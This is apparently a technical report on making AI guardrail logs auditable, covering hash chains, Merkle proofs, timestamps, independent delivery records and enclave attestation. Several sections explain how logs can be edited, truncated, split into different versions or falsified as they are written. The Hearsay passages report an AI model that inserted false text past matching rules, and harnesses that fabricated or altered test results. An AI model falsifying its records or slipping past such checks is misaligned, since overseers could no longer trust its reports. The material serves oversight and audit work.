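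Storage space is unlikely to be the deciding factor in whether to keep the full text or only hashes. If each prompt and its answer together contain 4,000 characters of plain English, the text of a million requests takes up about 4 gigabytes. Two 32-byte hashes for each of those requests take up 64 megabytes. The main drawbacks of keeping the text are the harm if it leaks and the work of protecting it.

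For the chat service, the best solution is probably to keep both hashes and text. The permanent record would hold the hashes, and a separate encrypted store, which few people could open, would hold the text for a fixed period. During that period, reviewers can judge the text again and use the hashes to check that nobody has replaced it. The operator can later delete the text without altering the permanent record, but nobody can then re-examine the guardrail's judgement, so any search for misses has to happen before the deletion.

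An operator that keeps the text of only flagged requests discards the evidence of evasion, because content the guardrail missed is by definition unflagged. Keeping a random 1% of all texts is better but still omits most misses. If the guardrail allowed ten prohibited answers in a month, a 1% sample would have only about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

### Secrets in guardrail logs

A guardrail log can leak sensitive data even if the operator never meant to store any. LiteLLM is a gateway through which applications send requests to AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault in how it logged responses from custom guardrails, which are checks that customers write themselves. Some of these guardrails returned the whole internal request instead of a short verdict. That request included the calling application's headers, which contained API keys and other credentials in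 readable form. LiteLLM removed such data elsewhere but not from guardrail responses, so it wrote the credentials to its logs.

Administrators could then see the keys in the spend logs, which track the cost of requests, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see them in its traces. LiteLLM rated the severity as high and listed the duration as unknown. The fault did not let callers get past authentication or change the model's behaviour, but someone who found a key in the logs might have been able to use it. That person's requests would then have appeared in the guardrail record under the key owner's account.

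LiteLLM advised customers to install version 1.82.3 or later, check which logs they had kept, replace any exposed credentials and restrict access to the logs. Hashing prompts would not have prevented the leak, because the keys were in the guardrail's response. Logging only a fixed list of permitted fields is safer than filtering out known secrets, because a filter misses secrets that appear in unexpected places. Permitted free-text fields, such as error messages, can still contain parts of a prompt, so the operator should replace them with fixed codes where possible.

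### Legal duties and standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A general chat service would not normally be high-risk, but one intended for screening job applicants probably would be.

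The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not list guardrail verdicts, thresholds or policy versions, so other providers have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

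These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The date was moved partly because the technical standards were late, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

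The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The AAI Institute notes the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use such systems. Six months may be too short if nobody discovers a bypass until someone has misused the answer. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months for their agent records, after comparing the requirements of several laws and security standards. CEN's draft bases retention on the possible harm, and if that harm is irreversible, the operator has to keep the logs until somebody can identify it and trace its cause.

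That draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for public comment on 28 May 2026. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. It would give providers a presumption of conformity with the law only if the EU then cited it in its Official Journal. The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", and suppliers may use the word that way in their claims. In this report, integrity means only that nobody has changed the entries since they were written.

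The draft standard relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both standards as under development.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft called for timestamps, component identifiers and detailed error records, including retries and fallbacks. The error records would help an auditor see what a service did when its guardrail failed. But the draft did not prescribe a format, so guardrail records from two operators who followed it might not be comparable.

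The amendment also gives operators outside the high-risk category a reason to keep guardrail records. It prohibits providers from offering systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The recitals include runtime prompt guardrails and content filtering among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The provider should also take corrective measures when someone observes or reports a circumvention. The recitals do not require a log, but a provider without one would struggle to show that its safeguards or corrections worked.

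## Dating the record and making changes visible

An operator that writes its own guardrail records can also change them. Suppose the chat service's output check times out on one answer, and the service delivers the answer anyway. The record of that timeout disproves the claim that no guardrail was bypassed, so the operator has a motive to edit or delete it. Linking records by their hashes makes many such changes visible. The remaining changes become visible if an outside party receives one of those hashes before the change is made.

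### A hash chain over four records

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of data, the hash of record $i$ is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here is a chain over four records of the output check. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. The first record has no predecessor, so it starts from zeros.

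| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer A: allow, delivered | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Answer B: block, withheld | 7c1e | b04d |
| 3 | Answer C: timeout, no verdict, delivered | b04d | 52f9 |
| 4 | Answer D: allow, delivered | 52f9 | e83a |

If somebody changes "no verdict" to "allow" in record 3, the record's hash changes from 52f9 to, say, 1d66. Record 4 still contains 52f9, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting record 3 also breaks the chain, because record 4 then follows record 2, whose hash is b04d.

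Deleting records from the end of a hash chain leaves the remaining links valid. If somebody deletes records 3 and 4 from a four-record log, the link between the first two still matches. In *BioFirewall*, a paper on a system that screens AI-planned genome edits, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out that every prefix of a valid chain is also valid. A shortened log therefore looks the same as one that was always short. To detect the deletion, an auditor needs the original final hash and number of records from a source outside the log.

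Somebody who controls the whole log can edit record 3 and then calculate new hashes for records 3 and 4, so that every link matches again. With four entries per request, the chat service writes about four million entries a month. A computer that calculates ten million hashes per second could redo a month's hashes in less than half a second. If the calculation uses a secret key, an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't produce matching hashes, but the operator still can because they have the key.

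In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 simulated actions by an AI agent. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions, including the last two. The chain revealed the change at every position except the last, which has no entry after it. The 90% detection rate depends on the positions they chose, because only one of the 10,000 entries had this weakness. They did not let the attacker recalculate the later hashes in these tests.

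### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A hash chain is an inconvenient way to prove a single record to an outsider. To connect record 3 to a final hash, an auditor needs every later record as well, which could mean millions of entries about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four records, the service first hashes each one to get $L_1$ to $L_4$, then calculates

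$$N_{12} = H(L_1 \parallel L_2), \qquad N_{34} = H(L_3 \parallel L_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(N_{12} \parallel N_{34})$$

The root depends on all four records. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the service gives the auditor an inclusion proof, made up of the record, its position, and the hashes $L_4$ and $N_{12}$. The auditor hashes the record to get $L_3$, combines it with $L_4$ to get $N_{34}$, and combines $N_{12}$ with $N_{34}$ to get the root. If the result equals a root the auditor already trusts, the tree contained this exact record. For four million records, the proof needs at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

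Steele, Birkholz and colleagues define a standard format for such proofs in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*. The log signs the root, and the proof gives the size of the tree, the record's position and the path of hashes. They recommend leaving the root out of the message so that the auditor's software has to calculate it. Otherwise the software might accept a valid signature on a root that doesn't match the proof.

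The format also covers consistency proofs, which show that records have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the log grows from four records to eight. The service supplies the combined hash of the four new records, and the auditor hashes the old root together with it. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes can need more hashes, but the check works the same way.

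*Agent Flight Recorder* repeats the last hash to fill gaps in its trees, so a tree of three records has the same root as a tree of four in which the fourth duplicates the third. Signing the number of records along with the root removes the ambiguity.

A Merkle tree makes proofs shorter, but an operator who holds the only copy of the root can still replace that root. The table compares the two structures.

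| Change | Hash chain kept only by the operator | Merkle tree and root kept only by the operator | Earlier final hash or root, with record count, held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit record 3 | Record 4 no longer matches | Root no longer matches | Change visible |
| Remove record 3 | Record 4 no longer matches | Root no longer matches | Change visible |
| Cut record 4 from the end | Nothing visible | Root no longer matches, if it already covered record 4 | Change visible |
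| Change record 3 and recalculate everything | Nothing visible | Nothing visible | Change visible |

### What a trusted timestamp proves

Placing a hash with an outside party is called anchoring. One way to do this is to send the latest root hash to a time-stamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, defines the exchange. The authority adds the time and a serial number to the hash, signs the result and returns it as a token. The service then checks that the token covers the hash it sent. The authority never receives the records, and it checks only the hash's type and length.

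The token proves that the hash existed by the stated time. Finding different records with the same hash is practically impossible, so the records existed by then too. But the token doesn't prove when the event happened or that the entry is true. Suppose record 3 gives 14:02 on 12 June as the time answer C went out, and the token is dated 15:00 the same day. The record existed by 15:00, but the answer could have gone out at 14:02, a day earlier or not at all. The authority would issue an equally valid token if the operator had written "allow" for a check that never ran.

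A timestamp shows only the latest time a record could have been written. To set an earliest time, the service can put the hash of each timestamp token into the next record. Nobody can predict the timestamping authority's signature, so the service must have added that record to the chain after receiving the token. The event the record describes could still have happened earlier.

Clocks can also be wrong. A token may state its accuracy. One dated 15:00:00 with an accuracy of one second was created between 14:59:59 and 15:00:01. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, Adams and colleagues allow two tokens to be ordered only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. If two tokens are each accurate to one second and their times are 1.5 seconds apart, either could have been created first. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas,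 Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

The chat service's own clocks are a more likely source of serious error. Suppose the operator raises a threshold at 14:00, and the gateway's clock is three minutes fast. A request that arrived at 13:58 appears in the log at 14:01, so an auditor would judge it by the wrong threshold. A token dated 13:59 would expose the error, because the record would have existed before the time written in it. If the clock were slow, the token would not expose the error, because the difference would look like an ordinary delay before timestamping. The operator can rely less on clocks by writing configuration changes into the same chain as the requests, so that the chain shows which the service recorded first.

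Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can issue backdated tokens. Auditors can then no longer trust any token signed with that key unless other evidence separates the genuine ones from the false. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a trail of every token it issues, or that the customer get tokens from two authorities. Keys also weaken with age, so an operator that stores records for many years should have old tokens timestamped again before the keys that signed them become weak.

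In the European Union, a timestamp can carry extra legal weight. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a planned system that checks what AI agents are authorized to do and periodically anchors its log. The system would eventually use qualified timestamps, which come from providers with a special status under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. According to Racioppi, eIDAS gives the anchored data a presumption of integrity, so anyone who claims the data changed after the timestamp would have to produce evidence. The presumption doesn't cover whether an entry was true when the operator wrote it. Mandato is unfinished and has no published measurements, so it illustrates the legal route but provides no evidence of how well it works.

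### Receipts from a transparency service

A transparency service, such as the one Kamimura's draft relies on, keeps an ordered log that other people can check, whereas a time-stamping authority can issue a token without publishing anything. In June 2026 the IETF published the underlying SCITT architecture as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). Its examples concern software supply chains, but the same components can register guardrail records.

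Before adding a signed statement to its log, the service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its registration policy. It then returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. If the content is sensitive, the statement can contain just a hash of it. The service has to register its policy in the same log, so an auditor can repeat the checks that applied on a given date.

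The registration time is when the service added the statement, which may be long after the operator wrote it. An operator could hold back the records of 12 June until 30 June and edit them in the meantime. The order of the log may not reveal the delay, because Birkholz and colleagues warn that it need not match the order in which statements were issued. An auditor should therefore compare the date in each record with its registration time. To make the comparison useful, the operator should commit in advance to a maximum delay, such as one hour. Records registered after that limit are weaker evidence, even if the operator is honest and an outage caused the delay.

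Registration proves only that the issuer produced a statement, not that the statement is true. The issuer can leave some statements unregistered, so an auditor should refuse any record that has no receipt.

Receipts can disclose more than the operator intended, because a proof may reveal the size of the log, as Steele and colleagues note. If the chat service registered each refusal in a log used only for refusals, every receipt would reveal the number of refusals to date. Registering one root per hour avoids this and reduces registrations from four million a month to 720. The operator can then use inclusion proofs to connect individual records to the registered roots.

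### Different versions for different readers

An operator can keep two versions of the same log. For example, a customer might see the genuine record 3, which shows a timeout, while the auditor sees a record 3 with an "allow" verdict. Each version has its own valid hashes, proofs and signatures, so neither reader can find anything wrong by checking only the version they were given.

Timestamps alone don't stop an operator from keeping several versions of a record and deciding months later which one to produce. Under RFC 3161, the operator can get a token for each version, and the tokens don't identify the customer who requested them. A transparency service makes this harder because other people can read its log, but the service could also be dishonest. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the standard for public logs of website certificates, says that a log can evade auditing by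 showing different clients inconsistent views. It therefore treats each log as a trusted third party.

Readers can detect a divided log by comparing the signed roots they received. If two roots cover the same number of records but differ, the signatures prove that the log's operator signed two versions. If the numbers of records differ, readers can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which can't be produced for conflicting versions. This works only if readers contact each other or send their roots to a common monitor.

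Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. If the same operator publishes two roots for one period, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. In their tests, the hash chain and the Merkle tree detected none of ten divided logs, while comparing the logs with the published roots detected all ten. The verifier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. The records must also be stored elsewhere, because a lost log can't be restored from a 32-byte root.

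A blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed on whom to trust. The chat service presumably knows who will audit its claim, so it could register each root with a transparency service and send a copy directly to the auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on one in advance. They did not test how those alternatives compare with their own system.

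### Replies sent before the record is safe

Anchoring can't protect a record that was never saved, so the service has to save the guardrail's verdict before it replies, as with the receipt entry. Otherwise, a crash after the reply could leave the operator with no evidence of what the guardrail did. Even a record the software has written may still be in temporary memory, where a power failure can erase it.

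In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured how much waiting for the record to reach storage slows a service. His prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks a request against a policy, writes a record and returns a signed receipt. In buffered mode it doesn't wait for the storage device, and the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. In the two synchronized modes it waits until the operating system reports that the record has reached storage. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting new records, which avoids a gap in the sequence.

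He ran the tests on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro processor. The main comparison used four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts, with 20 repetitions of 1,000 measured requests for each mode. The table gives medians across the repetitions.

| Mode | Median latency | Latency that 99% of requests stayed within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check without a record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
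| Buffered record | 0.142 ms | 0.238 ms | 27,193 |
| Synchronized, data only | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Synchronized, data and file details | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Waiting for storage reduced throughput from 27,193 to about 242 requests a second and increased median latency from about 142 microseconds to 16 milliseconds. Requests spent much of the 16 milliseconds waiting in line. The prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order, so adding workers did not increase throughput. It did increase median latency, from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

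This overhead is small for the chat service, which writes about 1.5 records per second on average, far below the measured limit of about 242. Even if each request waits for four separate 4-millisecond writes, a user who waits several seconds for an answer is unlikely to notice the extra 16 milliseconds. A service with several hundred requests per second would exceed the limit. Saving several records in one storage operation should raise throughput, but Beshane did not test this.

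These figures may not transfer to other systems. The prototype checks a single policy made of text patterns, with no AI model, and the tests leave out network delays and multiple servers. The figures also assume that the storage device has saved data when it reports doing so. Beshane rebuilt the system because the released prototype of its first version did not reproduce the performance claimed in his earlier paper. The new paper's narrower claims and recorded test conditions are valuable for that reason, but its benchmark, run by one author on one computer, still needs repeating.

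The prototype accepts the model name, user identity and time from the calling software without checking them. Whoever holds the signing key can suppress records before the system seals them into a Merkle tree, or sign two versions of the history. Someone could also restore an older copy of the whole log, which would pass the prototype's own checks. A user who kept a signed receipt could expose some of these changes by demanding the matching record and its inclusion proof. But Beshane states that neither the receipt nor the proof shows that the policy check or the model ran.

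### How often to anchor

The operator can rewrite anything recorded since the last anchor, undetected by outsiders. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the service anchors at intervals of $T$, about $\lambda T$ requests are exposed just before each anchor. The table applies this to the chat service, assuming even traffic over a 30-day month. The costs use the prices per anchor in *Agent Flight Recorder*, about $6.89 on Ethereum's main blockchain and $0.0023 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

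| Interval | Anchors per month | Requests exposed | Monthly cost, main blockchain | Monthly cost, cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 30 | 33,333 | $207 | $0.07 |
| One hour | 720 | 1,389 | $4,957 | $1.65 |
| One minute | 43,200 | 23 | $297,432 | $99 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation for each anchor on a test network but assumed the fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, so actual costs will vary. Calculating the roots takes little time. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, which suggests that the chat service's records for a whole month would take about four seconds.

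The best anchoring interval depends on how quickly somebody could find and change an embarrassing record. If the output check fails for an hour and an engineer notices after 20 minutes, daily anchoring leaves enough time to rewrite all the records of the incident. With anchors every minute, almost all the records made so far are already anchored when the engineer notices. For the chat service, one minute seems reasonable on the cheaper network, while hourly anchoring would be easier to justify if each anchor cost several dollars.

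Anchoring does not protect against a program that falsifies records as it writes them, however short the interval between anchors. An intruder who takes over the logging server can also write false entries and have them anchored on schedule. Earlier anchors protect only the entries from before the intrusion.

The operator should anchor on a time schedule instead of after a fixed number of records, because a fixed number could leave the latest records exposed for hours on a quiet night. It should also publish the schedule and anchor even when there are no new records. Otherwise an outsider can't tell a quiet period from one in which the operator delayed an anchor to gain time to change records. Someone outside the company has to watch for missing anchors, and the operator should log why each one was missed, since the blockchain, the transparency service or the time-stamping authority may have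 been unavailable.

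## Checking the record against one the operator does not write

Anchoring can't reveal a request that the service never logged, or a false verdict that the service wrote and anchored on schedule. To find these, an auditor needs an independent record of the same events, written by a party the operator does not control. For the chat service, suppose another company runs a delivery gateway that carries answers to users and logs each one. The operator runs a separate gateway, which writes the service's receipt entries.

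### Settling the terms before reading the records

The four elements of an auditable claim help only if the parties settle them before anyone reads a record. Otherwise, they can fit the claim to the result. For example, an operator who finds 40 attempts with no outcome might decide that interrupted requests were never part of the claim. The table lists the elements for one half of the chat operator's claim, that the output check ran on every answer. Testing whether the check judged those answers correctly requires other evidence.

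| Element | Entry for the chat service |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 3: the output classifier must assess every answer before delivery |
| Actions and period | Every generated answer delivered to a user of the service during the month, by any route |
| Records and writers | Request log, including verdicts (the operator); delivery log (the company that runs the delivery gateway) |
| Decision rule | One delivered answer without the required verdict refutes the claim; support requires a verdict for every delivered answer |

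In Zhao's method, the auditor then returns one of three verdicts. "Contradicted" means the records establish at least one violation within the claim's scope. "Supported" means the records cover every relevant action and show that each one met the policy. Otherwise the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing record.

A missing entry proves a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for that period. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, no surviving record contains the approval for an email, but a storage migration had destroyed the approval server's log for that hour. Somebody may have approved the email, so the correct verdict is "undecidable". The auditor can still report the lost log as a record-keeping failure.

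The method borrows from professional assurance standards, under which practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. Nobody has yet measured how well the method works for AI systems. Zhao suggests testing this by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why a signed log cannot support the claim

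Suppose the service handled 1,000,000 requests in the month and checked every answer. If it had also sent one unchecked answer by a route that writes no log, the operator's log would be the same, and so would its hashes, signatures and timestamps.

A decision rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both months. "Supported" would be wrong for the month with the unchecked answer, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other. A sound rule, meaning one that never returns a wrong verdict, must therefore return "undecidable". Stronger signatures would not help, because they protect log entries and the unchecked answer has no entry. Zhao proves more generally that if a violation could always be added without changing the independent records, no sound rule that relies on them can support the claim.

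The same argument applies to false entries. Suppose the delivery gateway recorded every answer, but only the operator recorded the verdicts. If one "allow" entry were false because the check never ran, both logs would look the same as if it had run. Supporting the operator's claim therefore requires independent evidence of the checks as well as the deliveries. The table above lists no independent record of the checks, so the operator could have known in advance that those records would not support its claim.

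This standard is strict, since almost any log could omit something. A reader may still reasonably believe that an operator with a good history left nothing out, and "undecidable" doesn't mean that an omission is likely. Zhao also leaves aside sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), which professional auditors use to accept some risk.

An auditor can get partial evidence by creating a small independent record, for example by sending 300 ordinary-looking requests from anonymous accounts, keeping the answers and looking for every exchange in the operator's log. If none is missing, the formula for a test with no successes gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of similar requests missing from the log. That would still allow about 10,000 missing requests a month, and the test covers only the routes the auditor used.

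Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. One delivered answer within the claim's scope is enough if it has no entry in a complete log of verdicts, even when the other 999,999 requests were handled perfectly or their records are lost. This gives a dishonest operator a reason to lose an incriminating log, because "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". A customer can reduce that incentive with a contract that treats an unexplained loss of records as a breach in itself.

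### The Hearsay experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software that writes a log falsifies it. The study used AI agents that fix program code, each running inside a harness, the software that passes messages to the model, carries out its actions and writes the log.

The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never produced, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 falsehoods, because nobody had changed an entry after aider wrote it.

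The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded the messages between harness and model, and the programs and file changes on the computer. They compared it with aider's log in both directions. Anything in the ledger but not in the log was an omission, and anything in the log but not in the ledger was an addition or a change. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods and flagged nothing in 28 unaltered aider logs.

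That test was easy because the researchers knew in advance what was false. They then altered logs from other runs and ran the comparison on each log without supplying the original.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged for added or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Five log formats, with some exceptions added after the researchers had read the logs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three formats, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
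| Two more formats, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. If only the exceptions named beforehand had been applied, the comparison in the first row would have wrongly flagged 37 logs instead of one. The chat service would need similar exceptions, for example for its preset block message, and should decide on them before the audit.

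The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted, which shows that an incomplete log is not proof of dishonesty. SWE-agent, another harness, ran unmodified, but in 19 of 28 runs with one model its log omitted actions that the model had requested. When a reply requested several actions at once, the harness rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Reading a log more carefully is a poor substitute for an independent record. One AI model detected 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. A panel of people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

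These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes and did not test content guardrails, so the detection rates may not transfer to a chat service. But the hash chain failed for a reason that applies to any log that one party writes alone. Auditors also may not find a better record already in place. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

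### Weaknesses of an independent record

Zhao's proofs assume that the independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it, and that the operator can't alter those records. An auditor should test both assumptions.

Ordinary software faults can make an independent record incomplete. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that checks agents' actions and measured how many log entries disappeared when several programs wrote to the log at once. The log lost 9.66% of its entries with two programs and 31.32% with eight, without any warning. If the delivery gateway lost 0.1%, its log would lack about 1,000 of the chat service's answers.

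The operator's log can help test the gateway. If the gateway has an entry for all 995,900 responses that the operator logged, the 95% upper bound on its loss rate is about three in a million. This assumes that the gateway is equally likely to lose any response. Comparing the two records can't reveal a response that bypassed both the operator's log and the gateway.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Under Zhao's model, another team in the same firm can run the gateway. That protects against a careless or dishonest AI team, but not against a manager who controls both teams. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, has the operator sign records and an outside custodian store them. The draft states that its guarantees do not hold if one organization has both roles, and acknowledges that a separate operator and custodian could still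 fabricate or suppress evidence together.

An outside custodian also doesn't make the record independent, because the operator still decides what to submit. Emirdag expects a gap in the sequence numbers to reveal a record suppressed before signing, but a gap appears only if the software had already numbered that record. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems in which witnesses outside the agents number each event. A missing entry then leaves a gap, but only on channels that pass through a witness.

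The delivery gateway misses any traffic that goes around it, and a route with no guardrail may well have no gateway either. Dai and colleagues prevented this by running each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the recording proxy. No outside connection succeeded in the 84 runs where they enforced this isolation. The chat operator could block all traffic from its model servers except to the delivery gateway, and let the auditor inspect the network rules and their history.

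The forum post *the agents used better integrity primitives than their …* lists three conditions for such a checkpoint: nobody can tamper with it, every action goes through it, and it is small enough to verify. According to the post, neither of the outside reports on the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face could prove that the investigators had all the transcripts.

An independently written record can also be false if the data was altered before it was recorded. In another experiment by Dai and colleagues, a harness changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false results. A separate record of exit codes, the numbers programs return to signal success or failure, exposed all 11 falsifications and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

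For the same reason, a delivery gateway that copies a "checked" label from the operator's software provides no independent evidence of the check. The gateway's records can show that an answer went out. If an outside company hosts the output classifier, that company can better show whether the classifier returned a verdict.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call should sign a receipt for it and publish the encrypted receipt in a public log. The company that hosts the classifier could do this for every text it assesses. It would issue no receipt for a text it never received, so the auditor would still need the delivery log to discover that a receipt was missing. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to issue receipts today, and that a dishonest service could collude with the operator.

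Model providers may already have useful records. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An operator that plans to rely on such copies should test whether it can retrieve all of them.

An independent record can be small. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the delivery gateway, these could be the time, the request identifier, the key and server that sent the answer, and a hash of the text.

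### A gateway with 150 extra responses

The chat service's log for the month contains 995,900 generated responses. It also has 40 attempts without an outcome, although every attempt should have exactly one. The delivery gateway recorded 996,050 generated responses, not counting preset messages about blocks and errors. The difference is

$$996{,}050 - 995{,}900 = 150$$

As with attempts and outcomes, the auditor has to match individual responses by request identifier, not just compare totals. Where the gateway has no identifier, the auditor can match on the hash of the text and the delivery time together. The hash alone is not enough, because many users receive identical short answers such as "You're welcome!"

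Each log entry should also match only one delivery. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their matching rules and asked it to add false text that the comparison would miss. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log, because the rules required only that the sentence appear there. After the researchers tightened the rule for repeated text, the model's next 50 attempts all failed. In the chat service, a rule without this limit could let one genuine "allow" entry cover thousands of unchecked copies of the same answer.

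Suppose that every logged response matches one delivery. Of the 150 remaining deliveries, 25 match attempts without outcomes and 125 match no attempt.

| Group | Number | What the two logs establish | Finding on the output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged responses with a delivery | 995,900 | The answers went out | Undecidable, because only the operator recorded the verdicts |
| Attempts with a delivery but no outcome | 25 | The answers went out and are within scope | Undecidable |
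| Attempts with neither a delivery nor an outcome | 15 | Nothing went out through the gateway | No violation, if the gateway's log is complete and no other route exists |
| Deliveries without an attempt | 125 | Somebody sent the answers through the gateway | Undecidable |

The 25 answers are the easiest to settle. The operator's log shows that the requests belong to the chat service, and the gateway shows that the answers reached users. The check may still have run if the service crashed after sending each answer but before writing the outcome. To find out whether it ran, the auditor needs the call log of the company that hosts the output classifier.

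If that log contains an "allow" verdict from before the delivery, the answer met the requirement and only the outcome entry is missing. If it contains a timeout with no verdict, the delivery contradicts the claim. If it contains no call for the answer, the delivery also contradicts the claim, provided the log is complete. Consecutive call numbers and a matching invoice would be good evidence of completeness. If the log has a gap at the time of the delivery, the finding for that answer remains "undecidable".

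The first question about the other 125 answers is whether they came from the chat service. A few may be responses to requests that arrived just before the month began, since the service has about eight requests in progress at any moment. Others may come from a test system or another product that shares the gateway account. They could also have come from the chat service by a route without logging or checks.

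Zhao describes a similar case, in which a mail gateway recorded four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log contained only three. A person could have used the same account, so the gateway's entry did not prove that the agent had sent the fourth. The auditor therefore needs the gateway's record of which key and server sent each of the 125 answers. If an answer came from the chat service's live system, the classifier company's log can settle it the same way as the 25.

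If that log is complete and contains no call for three of the 25 answers, the missing calls contradict the claim, whatever the auditor learns about the 125. The operator should still trace those three answers, because an unguarded route could keep producing bypasses every month.

Suppose instead that all 25 answers have an "allow" verdict that predates delivery and that the 125 came from another product. The auditor still can't decide the claim without also matching the other 995,900 responses with the classifier company's log and establishing that no answer could avoid the gateway. The operator should name that log as a required record before the next month begins, so the classifier company knows to keep it.

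## Proving that the guardrail ran on a particular response

If the chat service ran its output classifier itself, no outside company would have a log of the verdicts, and the auditor would have only the operator's word that the check ran. The missing evidence can come from an attestation, a signed statement of which code was running, backed by hardware or a cloud platform. The code runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose hardware protects the code and data inside it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for computation. This protects the data even if somebody has compromised the operating system.

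### From loading the guardrail to checking the proof

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to guardrails. It addresses cases where a developer advertises a public guardrail for an AI agent but skips it, misconfigures it or runs a modified version. Honest developers may want to keep their agent's instructions secret, so the proof must show that the advertised guardrail ran without revealing the agent.

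The developer puts the guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program with public code, then loads the program into an enclave. As the program loads, the platform calculates a hash of it, called the measurement, which changes if even one line of the guardrail changes.

The developer then loads the private agent, which is not part of the measurement. The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy in the wrapper. The proxy intercepts all inputs, tool calls and outputs, and applies the guardrail to them.

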